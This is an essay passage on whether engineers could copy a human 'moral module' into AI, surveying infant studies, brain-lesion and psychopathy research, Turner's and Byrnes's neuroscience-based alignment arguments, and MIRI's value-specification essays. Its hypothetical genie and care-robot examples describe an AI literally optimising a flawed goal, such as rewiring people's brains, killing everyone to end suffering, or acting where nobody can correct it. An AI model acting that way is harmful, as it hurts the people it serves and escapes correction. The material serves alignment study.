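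Other laboratories had trouble reproducing the result. *Do 15-month-old infants prefer helpers?* (Schlingloff, Csibra and Tatone, 2020) reports that exactly 16 of 32 infants reached for the helper, in a procedure run with detailed advice from Hamlin. ManyBabies, a consortium that repeats infant experiments in many laboratories at once, then ran a much larger test. Kelsey Lucca and colleagues analysed 567 infants aged five and a half to ten and a half months, from 37 laboratories. About 49% of those who saw the helper and the hinderer chose the helper. In a comparison condition, where the characters pushed an object that wasn't alive, about 56% chose the character that pushed it up. Neither figure differed reliably from chance.

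Some evidence still supports Hamlin. *Eleven-Month-Old Infants Preferentially Look at Helpers*, published in July 2026, reports that infants looked longer at a helper in a scene with a ball. It suggests that the results conflict because the ball scene may have a larger effect than the hill scene, and because looking may be a more sensitive measure than reaching, which gives each baby a single forced choice. *What 5000 babies can tell us about developing minds*, a 2026 review of the consortium's first decade, acknowledges that current methods have limitations that larger samples can't fix. So infants may have a real preference that the hill procedure fails to detect.

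But the original experiment now provides little evidence, and even a clear success at eleven months would be weak evidence for a moral module. An eleven-month-old has had people helping her for almost a year. She may also look at the helper because it seems a useful companion, without judging that the hinderer did anything wrong.

### What brain damage changes

If the brain has a moral module, an injury should be able to destroy it and leave other abilities intact. The closest cases involve damage to the prefrontal cortex, behind the forehead. In 1999 Steven Anderson and colleagues at the University of Iowa described two young adults who had suffered this damage as babies, one when a vehicle ran her over at 15 months and the other when surgeons removed a tumour at three months. Both had normal intelligence, stable homes and well-behaved siblings. Both grew up to steal, lie constantly and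 assault people, and neither showed guilt. When the researchers gave them moral dilemmas, they reasoned mostly about avoiding punishment, as ten-year-olds do.

The woman whose brain was injured in infancy later had a baby, and the researchers described her as dangerously insensitive to its needs. The maternal care in Hinton's example therefore depends on brain systems that an early injury can disrupt, which is a reason to worry about how robust an engineered copy would be.

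These two people's problems extended well beyond morality, so they may not have lost a distinct moral module. They couldn't hold jobs or plan for the future, and the man ran up large debts and ate frozen food without cooking it. In a card game for money, both kept choosing the decks that paid well immediately but lost more later. The damage seems to have impaired a general ability to learn from consequences, and morality is one of the things people learn that way. With only two patients, it is hard to be more precise.

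Adults who suffer similar damage are different because they have already learned the rules. Koenigs, Young and colleagues (2007), in *Damage to the prefrontal cortex increases utilitarian moral judgements*, studied six people with adult injuries to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex. This is the lower middle part of the prefrontal cortex, and it is needed for normal social emotions. The six had little empathy or guilt, though their intelligence was largely intact. The researchers gave them 50 short scenarios and compared their answers with those of 12 healthy people and 12 people with damage elsewhere in the brain.

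The patients answered normally on the 18 scenarios with no moral content and the 11 in which the harm was impersonal, as in the switch case. They also rejected all eight personal harms that nearly everyone rejects, such as abandoning a baby to avoid the burden of caring for it. They differed only on 13 hard cases, such as smothering a baby to save a group of people, where their odds of endorsing the harm were 4.7 times those of healthy people. For example, if 40% of healthy people endorsed smothering the baby, about 76% of the patients would.

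So the injury left most moral judgments unchanged and altered the ones where a strong feeling normally opposes a calculation. This looks like the loss of one input to moral judgment, and damage to other parts of the brain can change it too. *Hippocampal Damage Increases Deontological Responses during Moral Decision Making* (McCormick, Rosenthal and colleagues, 2016) found the opposite shift in people with damage to the hippocampus, which is best known for its role in memory. They were more likely than healthy people to refuse to harm one person to save several.

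### Where morality is in the brain

Early brain-imaging researchers hoped to find the moral part of the brain. They scanned people reading sentences such as "We break the law when necessary" and compared the results with scans of people reading "Stones are made of water". The moral sentences produced more activity in several regions, but those regions also handle emotion and thinking about other people's minds.

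Young and Dungan (2012) review the neuroscience of morality in *Where in the brain is morality?* and answer "everywhere and maybe nowhere". One important region is the right temporoparietal junction, above and behind the right ear. When researchers briefly disrupted it with a magnetic pulse, people paid less attention to intentions and became more lenient about failed attempts to harm someone. But people also use this region to explain and predict ordinary actions. Young and Dungan say that neuroscientists have found no region or system dedicated to morality, meaning one that handles only moral judgments and handles all of them, including judgments about cruelty, disloyalty and impurity.

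They also explain why a moral judgment may not need a faculty of its own. People judge the volume of a glass by combining its height and width, and nobody supposes they have a separate faculty for volume. People might judge an act wrong in the same way, by combining "she meant to", "she caused it" and "it hurt him". Greene and Young (2020), in *The Cognitive Neuroscience of Moral Judgment and Decision-Making*, add that the "moral brain" is now at risk of expanding to include the entire brain, at which point it would no longer be useful to look for it.

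Newer studies give Haidt's foundations more support, though it is limited. In *Moral foundations elicit shared and dissociable cortical activation modulated by political ideology*, Hopp, Amir and colleagues (2023) scanned 64 people as they judged short stories about different kinds of wrongdoing. Moral stories reliably activated regions involved in understanding other minds more than stories about breaches of convention did. But the detailed patterns of activity also differed between foundations, enough for the researchers to tell from a scan which kind of wrong a person was judging. Chen and colleagues (2025) scanned people as they watched a whole feature film with no task. They found four dimensions of moral inference, which they call virtue, vice, hierarchy and rebellion, with distinct but partly overlapping brain patterns.

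Distinct patterns of brain activity are weaker evidence for a moral module than distinct brain regions would be. A researcher could probably tell from a brain scan whether someone was reading about dogs or boats, but that wouldn't show that people have a module for dogs.

Mikhail could fairly object that a moral grammar is a claim about what the mind computes, and that the machinery might be spread across the brain. The scans don't refute this, but they suggest that human morality is modular only in a loose sense. It draws on specialised systems, and damage to each distorts moral judgment in a different way, but as far as anyone can tell, all of them have other functions too. Hall may be right that something inborn shapes the moral codes people can learn, but the evidence is mostly against a distinct organ of conscience that engineers could study and copy.

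### People who know and don't care

Even if the evidence is misleading and humans do have an inborn moral module, it wouldn't necessarily guarantee good behaviour. The obvious reason for doubt is psychopathy, a personality disorder whose signs include superficial charm, dishonesty, and a lack of empathy and guilt. The relevant question is whether psychopathic people fail to recognise wrongs or recognise them and do them anyway.

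Early evidence suggested that psychopaths fail to recognise moral wrongs. *Psychopaths and blame* explains the usual test, which asks whether an act would still be wrong if someone in authority allowed it. Children as young as three say that talking in class is fine if the teacher permits it but that hitting isn't. The psychologist James Blair found that a small sample of psychopathic offenders didn't reliably make this distinction. Oddly, they were too strict, tending to say that every transgression would be wrong even if an authority allowed it. This might reflect moral blindness, but the prisoners might also have been trying to impress the interviewer.

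In *Can psychopathic offenders discern moral wrongs?* (2012), Aharoni, Sinnott-Armstrong and Kiehl therefore gave 109 imprisoned offenders a forced-choice version of the task, which left less room for strategic answers. Offenders' total psychopathy scores didn't predict how well they told moral wrongs from conventional ones, although some components of the score did.

Marshall and colleagues pooled 23 studies, with 4,376 participants, that used other tests of moral judgment. They found that psychopathy had a correlation of 0.16 with unusual choices in dilemmas like the trolley cases and 0.10 with less developed moral reasoning. A correlation of 0.16 means that psychopathy accounts for less than 3% of the variation in people's choices. This difference in judgment is very small compared with the large difference in conduct.

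An experiment with 102 students separated the two more directly. In *High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment*, the researchers asked about each dilemma both "Is it acceptable to…?" and "Would you…?" Students with more psychopathic traits were more likely to say they would sacrifice someone, but no more likely to call the sacrifice acceptable. In terms of the care robot, the harm score was normal but the planner gave it little weight.

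This picture is a little too simple. *Beyond Trolleyology*, a 2024 review, describes an American study that asked some people what they personally found acceptable and others what society would find acceptable. The results suggested that psychopathy affects both personal standards and the understanding of society's rules. Marshall and colleagues also report preliminary signs that psychopathic people weigh the moral foundations differently, and some of the studies found less concern with harm and fairness. So their moral knowledge may be imperfect, but it is much better than their behaviour, and whatever keeps most people from acting badly must involve more than knowing what is bad.

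### People with working consciences

People whose consciences work perfectly well have done terrible things, so a defender of the moral module can't just reply that psychopaths have a broken one and that engineers would take care to build one that works.

Some people have had consciences with the wrong content. In 1974 the philosopher Jonathan Bennett discussed a fictional example, Mark Twain's Huckleberry Finn, who helps his friend Jim escape from slavery. Huck's conscience torments him because he has grown up believing that Jim is someone's property and that helping him is theft. He lies to protect Jim out of sympathy and concludes that he is a bad boy. Many real people in slave-owning societies must have had consciences like Huck's, and most of them presumably obeyed their consciences.

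Less dramatic differences remain common. PsyPost's *Decoding morality across cultures* reports on a study of 25 populations by Mohammad Atari and colleagues, who found that how strongly people endorsed moral values such as purity, loyalty and equality varied across cultures. Hall and Haidt would expect this, since both think that culture shapes what nature leaves open. But it means that an inborn moral faculty can work as it should and still give a child the values of whatever society they grow up in. Anyone hoping to use such a faculty for value loading would still have to choose which society it learns from.

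At other times people act against their conscience. In the psychologist Stanley Milgram's 1963 experiment, a man in a lab coat told 40 volunteers to give another man increasingly severe electric shocks, which were in fact fake. Many of them sweated, trembled and protested, evidently recognising that something was wrong, but 26 of the 40 continued to the highest level.

The historian Christopher Browning described a far worse case in *Ordinary Men* (1992), his study of a German reserve police battalion in occupied Poland. Its roughly 500 members were mostly middle-aged men from Hamburg, and nobody had selected them for cruelty. In July 1942 their commander, in tears, told them they had to shoot the Jewish women, children and old people of the town of Józefów, and he offered to excuse any of the older men who didn't feel up to it. About a dozen stepped forward. Others dropped out once the shooting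 started, but the battalion killed about 1,500 people that day. Many of the men were sickened and bitter that evening, but Browning found that later massacres troubled them less.

If humans have a moral faculty, these men very likely had one. Most had probably never seriously hurt anyone before. Their consciences made them feel disgust at the first massacre, but the disgust was too weak to stop most of them, and it faded as they kept killing. A machine's moral module that failed in the same way would lack both authority over the machine's behavior and persistence.

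Even so, most people never kill anyone, and guilt and sympathy are surely part of the reason. But conscience has never been the only restraint. Neighbours gossip, police make arrests, and others usually step in before a single person can do much damage. For the men of the battalion, most of these outside pressures favoured killing instead. The authorities ordered it, and a man who refused risked looking like a coward to his friends.

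Hall would probably answer that machines could have better consciences than ours, since he thinks ours set a low standard. That may be possible, because a designer doesn't have to copy the human tendency to obey authority figures. But then confidence in a machine's conscience has to come from its engineering, because the human example supports only the weak claim that a conscience makes good behaviour more likely.

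## Could a fixed circuit recognise harm in a mind that learns its own concepts?

A harm score can only penalise a plan for hurting the woman if the robot has some way to represent that the plan would hurt her. In a learning system, it does this with a concept it has formed on its own. The designers have to write the harm score before they know what that concept will look like or where the system will store it.

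In 2022 Alex Turner, then an AI alignment researcher at Berkeley, argued that the same obstacle, which he called information inaccessibility, limits how human genes can shape human values. If he is right, evolution can't have given people a conscience by wiring guilt to the idea of cheating, and an engineer who hopes to copy the human conscience needs another explanation of how it works.

### Why genes can't point to a learned idea

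Genes can build some detectors. The nerve cells that carry signals out of the eye grow in much the same place in everyone, so genes can specify a circuit that attaches to them, responds to anything shaped roughly like a baby's face, and triggers a reward. The circuit can work before the person has learned anything, because it depends only on the layout of the eye.

Death is different because a newborn has no concept of it. A child learns one later, perhaps from a dead bird or a grandparent's funeral, and the brain stores it in whatever cells the learning process happens to recruit. Another child's brain will use different cells, and her concept may differ too if her parents have told her that the dead live somewhere else. If genes connected the fear system to one particular cell in the temporal lobe, that cell might help represent death in one child and trains in another. So genes can't directly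 specify a circuit that fires when, and only when, a person thinks about death. Turner says the same about noticing a scam, thinking about cheating on a partner and judging that someone has higher status.

He doesn't deny that genes influence all these thoughts. Genes build the brain that does the learning, much as engineers choose the data and training method for a neural network. But engineers who want a machine to value trees face the same problem. They could write a rule that counts the trees in the machine's world model, but nobody can know which of the machine's many numbers will represent trees until it has been trained.

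Turner thinks at least one of three things must be true: evolution solved the problem in a way engineers can copy, it solved the problem in a way they can't, or genes have no direct access to most of the interesting things people think about and human values come from something simpler. He favours the last option and thinks it would be enormous news for alignment, because it would mean people come to care about each other without an inborn detector for most of what they care about.

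The argument might fail if learned concepts form in predictable places. Nearly everyone's brain detects edges at the back of the head, and perhaps the concept of a person always forms at some fixed distance from there. Turner replies that people born blind organise these areas very differently. A circuit that checked the usual place would miss their concept of a person, and they would lose whatever concern for others the circuit provided. Since blind people care about others as much as anyone does, he concludes that there is probably no such circuit.

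Some learned concepts sit in predictable regions of the brain, but the regions are too large for a fixed circuit to single out one concept. In 2020 N. Apurva Ratan Murty and colleagues scanned people born blind while they felt 3D-printed faces with their hands, and found a preference for faces in roughly the region where sighted people have one. The patch of cortex that specialises in written words is also in about the same place in most readers. Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher, allows that the concept of death might sit in the same place in most people to the nearest millimetre. But a cubic millimetre of cortex contains tens of thousands of neurons, and a circuit attached to all of them would fire at many things besides death.

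Turner at first gave less than a 4% chance that evolution had found some cleverer circuit for detecting thoughts about other people. After talking to the researcher Richard Ngo, he put the chance that genes have access to several interesting kinds of thought at 8%. In August 2022 he cut it to 3%, partly because of an old dispute about pecking in chicks. Konrad Lorenz had treated it as innate, and Daniel Lehrman answered with evidence that it develops from movements the embryo makes inside the egg. Turner was very confident, given that his argument rested largely on reasoning rather than experiments. The replies to him give some reason to be less sure, although part of the disagreement is about what should count as access.

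### Letting a crude detector train a better one

Jacob Cannell, who writes about brains and AI, thinks evolution has solved this problem many times through what he calls proxy matching. Genes supply a crude detector that tends to fire when the important thing is present. The brain learns what else is going on when the detector fires, and the learned concept gradually takes over from the detector.

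His model is imprinting. A newly hatched chick follows any large moving object that stays close, which is nearly always the hen. It soon learns what she looks like and follows only her. The chick's genes don't have to specify her appearance, only a crude detector that can distinguish her from the other things a chick meets in its first days. Because the detector is crude, a chick that meets a human at the wrong moment may follow the human instead.

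Cannell explains more complicated emotions in steps. For jealousy, inborn circuits first fix a person's attention on somebody attractive. Other circuits respond to signs of interest such as smiles, laughter, touching and gaze direction. Together they could pick out the idea "the person I want is attracted to someone else", although no single circuit represents it.

One computer model learns in roughly this way. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* describes a 2012 paper by Ullman, Harari and Dorfman about how infants might learn to tell where people are looking. Their simulated infant starts with an inborn face detector and a simple cue for one object making another move, but no representation of gaze direction. It labels the likely mover a "hand" and learns to recognise hands. It then uses the face detector to work out the direction of people's gaze, assuming that eyes tend to point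 at hands.

Turner answers that imprinting isn't a hard case, because the eye can register a large moving object directly. He asks what the proxy would be for "this person is cheating me". It would have to track cheating well enough to explain why people care so much about punishing cheats, and every one he thinks of seems implausible to him. Cannell replies that a proxy only has to be reasonably reliable, and only in a fairly normal upbringing.

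That seems a good defence of proxy matching as biology, but it is much less comforting to someone who wants a guarantee. When a chick imprints on a human, the mechanism is working normally in conditions it wasn't suited to. No designer has a track record with the kind of upbringing that a machine more intelligent than any human would have.

### Signals from the body

The alignment researcher Jan Kulveit thinks Turner has the order of evolution backwards. Turner imagines a finished mind full of unlabelled concepts and asks how genes could locate particular ones. But bodies regulated themselves long before they had brains like ours. Cells cooperate to build an elephant without direction from its cortex, and creatures with no nervous system still find food and avoid danger. When the cortex evolved, chemical systems for states like hunger and fear already existed, and it received signals about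 them through interoception, the sense of the body's own condition.

On Kulveit's account, the cortex learns partly by predicting these signals. A man with a knife makes the heart race, so a child learns the concept of a dangerous man together with the racing heart, and nobody has to find the concept afterwards and attach fear to it.

Turner agreed that he should have discussed this. But he asked what evidence there was that such links reach abstract ideas, and he couldn't see how signals from the body would make love for one's family any easier to specify. Kulveit says it's unclear whether his mechanism counts as direct or indirect access. They disagree less than it appears, since both think that genes fix some fairly simple signals and that learning connects ideas to them.

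Kulveit's mechanism is awkward to copy, though, because it needs a body whose states track what matters. The care robot has a battery level and a motor temperature, and neither changes when the woman is frightened. Its designers could invent an artificial bodily signal that rises with her distress, but they would first need a way to detect that distress.

### Values that run in families

The evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller objects that twin data don't fit Turner's picture. A 2015 analysis of 17,804 traits and more than 14 million pairs of twins put average heritability at 49%, meaning that genetic differences accounted for about half of the differences between the people studied. Political values are about 40% heritable, and researchers have also found genetic influences on religious belief, sensitivity to injustice and attitudes to dishonesty. Heritability also often rises with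 age. For intelligence, it rises from about 20% in infancy to about 80% in adulthood, which would be surprising if genes set up a few simple rewards before birth and experience did everything else.

Miller also thinks the argument proves too much. Genes build hearts and spines without containing a scan of the finished product. Our failure to imagine how genes could code for an abstract fear of death doesn't show that they can't.

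The comparison with the heart is easier to answer, because each step in a heart's growth works on tissue that earlier steps have put in a known place, whereas a child learns the concept of death from conversations and funerals, which don't put it in a predictable place in the brain. Turner leaves room for genes to produce complicated results, but argues that they can't do it by wiring a fixed circuit to something whose position depends on what the child happens to hear.

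Heritability measures how far differences between people go along with differences in their genes. It doesn't identify the mechanism. Miller's own list of heritable traits includes voter turnout, and evolution can't have supplied a circuit for recognising elections. Genes may make some people mind disapproval more than others, which in a modern democracy could lead them to vote. Quintin Pope, who developed these ideas with Turner, said he had expected genes to explain about half the variation in values anyway. Byrnes offers an explanation for why heritability rises with age. A girl whose temperament would suit authoritarian politics won't be an authoritarian if nobody has ever put the case to her, but by adulthood she will have heard it and found it appealing.

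Miller's best argument is that animals are very good at avoiding predators, choosing mates and looking after their young, so any limit on the wiring can't have held evolution back much. Turner answers by imagining frogs in a pond with a dangerous undercurrent that gives no visible sign. Adult frogs learn where it is, but evolution might have no way to make frogs fear it, because an inborn detector would have nothing to detect. A biologist who studied the frogs' many successful adaptations would never notice the missing one. The success of animals is therefore compatible with Turner's limit, but Miller can still say that the limit rarely matters. His evidence does rule out a mind in which genes have little to do with adult values, though it doesn't show how to engineer a detector for harm.

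### Shard theory

Turner and Pope proposed shard theory in 2022 to explain where values come from if genes can't install them directly. They think most of the brain's circuits start out more or less random, that a few crude inborn rewards shape them, and that a person's values are the many separate habits of wanting that result.

Their example is a baby who likes juice. Sugar triggers an inborn reward, which strengthens whatever the brain was doing just before, such as grabbing the juice pouch. Later the baby learns to turn around to look for the pouch, and later still to work out where it might be. By then she has a "shard", a cluster of learned tendencies that becomes active in certain situations and steers her toward plans that end in juice. Her genes did not need to encode a concept of juice for this shard to form. Shards for friends and for a parent's approval grow in a similar way,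 and her behaviour depends on how they all compete and combine.

The theory probably oversimplifies human psychology. *Shard theory is it true for humans* finds that the theory's emphasis on context fits what psychologists know about conditioning, but that the theory leaves out top-down influences, which may make value learning less local. For example, someone who reads a book about slaughterhouses and gives up meat changes dozens of eating habits at once, even though all of those habits had still been rewarded.

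If shard theory is even roughly true, there is no human moral module to copy, but there is a process that produces human values, and we could try to copy that. Pope made the case for this in a 2023 interview with the podcast AXRP, comparing it to reproducing a painting, which you can do by photographing it or by asking a painter to paint another. The photograph gets the colours right at every point, but misses the texture of the brushwork unless someone thought to record it. The painter is less exact, but is more likely to reproduce things nobody thought to ask for. Pope thinks we can't list everything that matters about human values, so we should try to repeat whatever produces them. His interviewer, Daniel Filan, pointed out that getting a good camera is a lot easier than learning to paint well.

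Filan's objection is serious. An engineer can't repeat all of human childhood, so she has to decide which parts matter, and that brings back some of the guesswork Pope hoped to avoid. Human childhood also produced the men of the police battalion that carried out the massacre at Józefów, so even a faithful copy of it wouldn't guarantee good values.

### Byrnes's two-part brain

Shard theory leaves the crude rewards largely undefined, and Byrnes has spent years studying what they are. He divides the brain into two parts. The learning part, which includes the cortex, builds a person's whole understanding of the world from experience. The steering part, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, contains circuits that genes specify in detail, and it determines what the learning part finds rewarding. It has its own simple visual system, which responds to movement, faces and threats before the cortex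 has finished processing the scene.

The steering part has no concept of a professional rival or an admired colleague. People still feel ashamed when they make a mistake in front of one, so information about who is watching must somehow reach the steering part. *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2026), the latest version of Byrnes's main paper on this, describes what a person has learned as a large, unlabelled data structure and asks how the brain "grounds" the concepts in it. His answer is a set of predictors, which he also calls Thought Assessors.

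In a fear of spiders, for example, an inborn detector in the brainstem responds to small scuttling shapes and gives the body a jolt. A predictor receives signals from all over the cortex and learns which tend to come just before the jolt. After a few spiders, the predictor can set off the jolt by itself, so the person also jumps when told there is a spider on her collar. This account is close to Cannell's proxy matching, but it also proposes where in the brain the matching happens.

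The predictor could easily learn the wrong association. If the person was daydreaming about a beach holiday when the spider appeared, it might learn to jolt her whenever she thinks of beaches. Byrnes suggests that the spider detector also draws her attention to what she is seeing, which interrupts the daydream, and that this predictor learns only while her attention is on what she sees.

In *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, which first appeared in 2024, Byrnes uses the same parts to explain how one person's suffering could matter to another:

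1. Inborn detectors for faces, voices and ways of walking switch on a signal that means, roughly, "I am thinking about a person". A predictor extends this signal to people who aren't in the room.
2. The signal briefly turns attention away from one's own bodily feelings.
3. For a fraction of a second, the feeling concepts active in the cortex are therefore the ones that go with the other person. If she looks upset, the concept of being upset is active.
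4. A predictor that learned from one's own case what being upset is like now responds to hers, and the steering part can tell from the signal in step 1 that the feeling belongs to someone else.
5. A further setting marks her as a friend or an enemy. If she is a friend, her displeasure feels bad, and if she is an enemy, it feels good.

How strongly a person reacts also depends on how important the encounter seems, so a boss's bad mood has more effect than a neighbour's. Byrnes thinks the same circuit makes people want approval. The circuit fires strongly when somebody makes eye contact with them, and that person is usually thinking about them at that moment.

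If this is right, people have a fixed circuit that recognises some kinds of harm without containing a definition of harm. That is the most encouraging result so far for anyone who wants to build a moral module, but the same circuit produces either compassion or cruelty depending on one setting.

The circuit also misses a lot. In *Social drives 1*, from November 2025, Byrnes lists ways sympathy can fail. People may not be paying attention, may not see the sufferer as a person, may regard her as an enemy or as unimportant, or may wrongly think she is fine. Because another person's pain is unpleasant to think about, sympathy itself gives them a motive to look away or decide that she isn't suffering. The circuit can also fire for things that have no welfare, such as teddy bears.

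Byrnes acknowledges that the evidence for his theory is uneven. He is very confident about the two-part brain and the predictors, fairly confident about the role of attention, and much less sure about the compassion circuit, which he calls speculative and "oversimplified at best". According to Asterisk, a 2023 study of the mouse brain found a disproportionate number of distinct cell types in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem, as one would expect if those regions contain the detailed instructions that evolved. Fruit flies have about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron that send signals to different compartments of a learning centre, which looks like a simple version of many predictors with many teaching signals. Neither finding tests the compassion circuit. One reader of *Social drives 2* also objected to the social theory, arguing that wanting approval could explain why people keep enforcing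 a norm but not why they started.

### A harm detector for the care robot

The care robot's microphone is like the eye in Turner's argument, because its signals arrive at a place the designers know in advance. They can therefore build a fixed circuit that detects cries of pain. By itself, the circuit would be unreliable at detecting harm, because it would go off during hospital dramas on television and miss the woman trapped silently under her blankets.

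So the designers might follow Byrnes and let the cry detector train a predictor. Suppose the predictor gives each kind of situation a harm value between 0 and 1. After each event it moves halfway towards what the detector reports, which is 1 for a cry and 0 for silence:

new value = old value + ½ × (report − old value)

The value for "woman on the floor" starts at 0. The woman falls three times and cries out each time, so the value rises to 0.5, then 0.75, then 0.875. The robot now treats a fall as harmful even in a room where its microphone can't hear her, which it couldn't do with the cry detector alone.

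Then she falls twice and is too winded to make a sound. The detector outputs 0 both times, and the value drops to about 0.44 and then 0.22. The robot is learning that silent falls are harmless. Byrnes describes the human version of this problem in *Social drives 1*. If seeing the spider were the only thing that counted, people would learn that closing their eyes made them safe. The remedy is to let the predictor learn only when the detector's output is reliable. But the robot then needs a way to tell when silence means that nothing is wrong, and a fixed circuit that detects cries can't provide one.

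Engineers have one big advantage over evolution: they can look inside the trained system. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), Byrnes compares three ways of labelling emotional concepts in a future AI that learns as the brain does. Its designers could (1) copy the biological method, (2) let the system watch a lot of people, perhaps on YouTube, and then search inside it for the concepts it has formed, or (3) build the concepts by hand. He suspects that the third option hardly makes sense, because most of the work is connecting a concept like distress to everything else in the world, and the system has to learn those connections. He leans towards the second, though he has a worry about it that applies to any module whose labels stop changing.

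This makes Turner's argument much weaker when applied to machines. Designers who can't know in advance where the robot will keep its concept of distress may be able to find it after training, and researchers can already read some moral concepts inside language models. But a module added after training isn't a fixed circuit present from the start. Byrnes has a related complaint about LeCun's hand-specified cost. The designers also have to identify the concept correctly, and they may get far fewer attempts than evolution had.

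The designers would also have to decide whom the module covers. Byrnes suggests using ordinary machine-learning classifiers to detect human faces and speech, in place of the brain's inborn ones. That might work for the care robot until the woman comes home from hospital with an oxygen mask and slurred speech. If the classifiers no longer recognise her as a person, the robot's concern for her could fade when she needs it most. The same classifiers could still mistake her granddaughter's talking doll for a person.

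### When the robot's concepts change

Even a correct connection can go out of date. A commenter on Byrnes's *Intro to brain-like AGI safety* gives the example of a parent. Whatever detects "my child" starts by recognising a baby and has to keep learning as the baby grows up. The parent's concepts also change, and a detector that isn't updated to match them will slowly become less accurate, even if the child stays the same.

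That suggests the module should never stop learning, but Byrnes finds a problem whether it continues or stops. Suppose the robot's predictor keeps training on the cry detector's output, and the woman has a stroke that leaves her unable to cry out. The detector now registers no distress whatever happens to her, so the predictor gradually learns that nothing hurts her. This is a case of Goodhart's law, since crying was a proxy for harm and no longer tracks it. If the designers instead freeze the predictor before the stroke, while it is still accurate, the robot's world model keeps developing, and the patterns the predictor learned to read no longer mean what they did.

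Peter de Blanc described an extreme form of the second problem in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011). An agent's ontology is the set of things and states that its world model contains. If designers define the agent's goal in terms of those states and the agent then replaces its model with a better one, the goal may no longer refer to anything. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis, and the agent has to resolve it before it can plan.

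He suggests that the agent translate between its models by matching each state in the new one to the old state that behaves most like it, then carrying over the old score. Suppose, with invented figures, that a robot's first model has only two states for a woman lying still, "asleep" with a harm score of 0 and "injured" with a score of 8. In that model, a sleeping woman has a 95% chance of staying silent for the next minute, and an injured one has a 30% chance. The robot later learns to recognise a third state, "unconscious", in which the chance is 99%. "Asleep" is much the closer match, so unconsciousness gets a harm score of 0.

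A real translation would compare many predictions instead of one, and these might include that a sleeping woman wakes up when someone shakes her. But the method preserves what the old model predicted well, which may have little to do with why anyone cared about the difference between sleep and injury, so a better world model could make the harm score worse.

People seem to cope fairly easily when their concepts change. A child who learns that her dog is made of cells doesn't stop loving it. Turner doubts that genes contain a procedure for handling this, but admits he doesn't know how people do it. Pope suggests that learning systems always use many overlapping descriptions of the world, and that values attach to several of them early on. On this view, the girl's love is attached to the dog's name, its bark and her memory of last summer long before she learns about cells, and she still has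 all of these afterwards.

If Pope is right, people's values survive because those values are spread through what people know, and a separate module that reads one signal lacks that protection. Designers could give the robot's harm score hundreds of connections and have some process renew them as the robot's concepts change. But that process, rather than the fixed module, would then determine what counts as harm.

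## Is the hard part writing the values down, or making the system care about them?

Even if the care robot's harm score could detect anything its designers specified, they would still have to decide what to specify, which is the content condition. For years, many alignment researchers thought writing this down by hand was close to hopeless. But chatbots now answer moral questions sensibly although nobody wrote the answers into them, and researchers disagree about whether writing the values down was ever the hard part.

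### Giving a moral theory to a genie

Muehlhauser and Helm wrote *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* (2012) for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that did much of the early work on alignment. They argue that human values are too complex to specify easily. They imagine an all-powerful genie that demands one consistent moral theory and will then enforce it literally, throughout the universe, forever.

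If you tell the genie to maximise pleasure, and define pleasure as the brain activity that makes sensations pleasant, it could rewire everyone to feel ecstatic while lying still on the ground. If you tell it to minimise suffering, it could painlessly kill everybody. If you tell it to satisfy people's desires, it will run into desires that conflict, such as those of two sisters who each want their mother's house for themselves. The genie would find it easier to change both sisters so that they only want to lie on the ground.

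Rules do no better, because they conflict and leave gaps. Even "do not harm humans" needs a definition of harm, and if harm means physical pain, the genie would again rewire people's brains. Muehlhauser and Helm also doubt that a machine could safely learn ethics from examples, because it might learn a coincidental pattern instead. They retell a possibly apocryphal story about an army that trained a network to spot tanks in a forest. The photographs with tanks were taken on a sunny day and those without on a cloudy one, so the network had learned to detect sunshine.

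Asking people what they value is also unreliable. In an experiment that Muehlhauser and Helm describe, men chose the more attractive of two photographed faces, and the researchers sometimes secretly handed them the other one. Very few noticed the switch, and the rest happily explained why they preferred a face they had just rejected.

Muehlhauser and Helm admit they haven't shown that every moral theory fails, and they list more than a dozen they had no space to examine. Their argument also depends heavily on the genie taking instructions literally. A person told to reduce suffering doesn't start killing people, because she knows what the speaker meant and cares about it. The genie lacks that knowledge, that concern, or both, and much of the later debate is about which.

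MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky gave an earlier example in *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007). Your mother is trapped in a burning building, and you have a device that makes whatever outcome you specify more likely. It doesn't understand English, so you set it to increase her distance from the centre of the building. The gas main explodes and throws her body high into the air. If you forbid explosions, she falls from a second-floor window and breaks her neck.

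You could go on adding exceptions indefinitely. Yudkowsky points out that your brain has no stored rule against blowing up buildings with your mother inside. You reject the plan because you foresee that she would die, and you want her alive. You also want her unburned, not terrified, and able to see her family afterwards. He concludes that "there is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality". The device needs the values that produce your objections, because no list of the objections will ever be complete.

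### What one missing value can do

In *Value is Fragile* (2009), Yudkowsky argues that getting most of a morality right might produce a worthless result rather than a mostly good one. He imagines a mind that has nearly all human values but lacks boredom, the desire not to do the same thing over and over. It finds the best possible experience and replays it until the end of time.

The care robot could make the same mistake on a smaller scale. Suppose it plans the woman's days using a score that covers everything she cares about except variety (the figures here are invented). Her best day, with leek soup, a phone call from her sister and *Casablanca*, scores 10. Ordinary, varied days average 6. Over ten years, or 3,650 days, varied days would score 21,900 and repeating the best day would score 36,500, so the robot repeats the best day. The score is right for the first day, but each repetition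 is worth less to her. If each is worth half as much as the one before, the decade is worth 10 + 5 + 2.5 and so on, which never reaches 20, the value of two of her best days.

One objection is that any intelligent mind would get bored, because trying new things is useful. Yudkowsky replies that most goal-seekers benefit from exploring only until they find something good, and then do best by mostly sticking with it. He thinks the human desire for some novelty for its own sake is a quirk of how humans evolved.

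He doesn't say that every omission would be ruinous. If the robot's score left out the woman's liking for marmalade, she would have 3,650 slightly worse breakfasts. In *In Praise of Boredom*, also from 2009, he names sympathy, boredom and consciousness as the qualities whose loss would do the most harm. So some omissions would do far more harm than others, and the difficulty is knowing which ones are serious before making them.

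The example also requires that nobody can step in. Otherwise the real woman would complain by the third showing of *Casablanca*, and an engineer would fix the score. Yudkowsky himself doesn't expect such a near miss. *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, a page on the website for his 2025 book with MIRI's Nate Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, repeats the case of the missing novelty and calls it implausible. The reason given is that engineers skilled enough to load every value but one would almost surely be able to stop the machine from acting before they had finished. So the argument from fragility shows that a near miss could be terrible in a machine that nobody can correct, but it is little help in predicting how close engineers will get to the right values.

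### How much is written in the genome?

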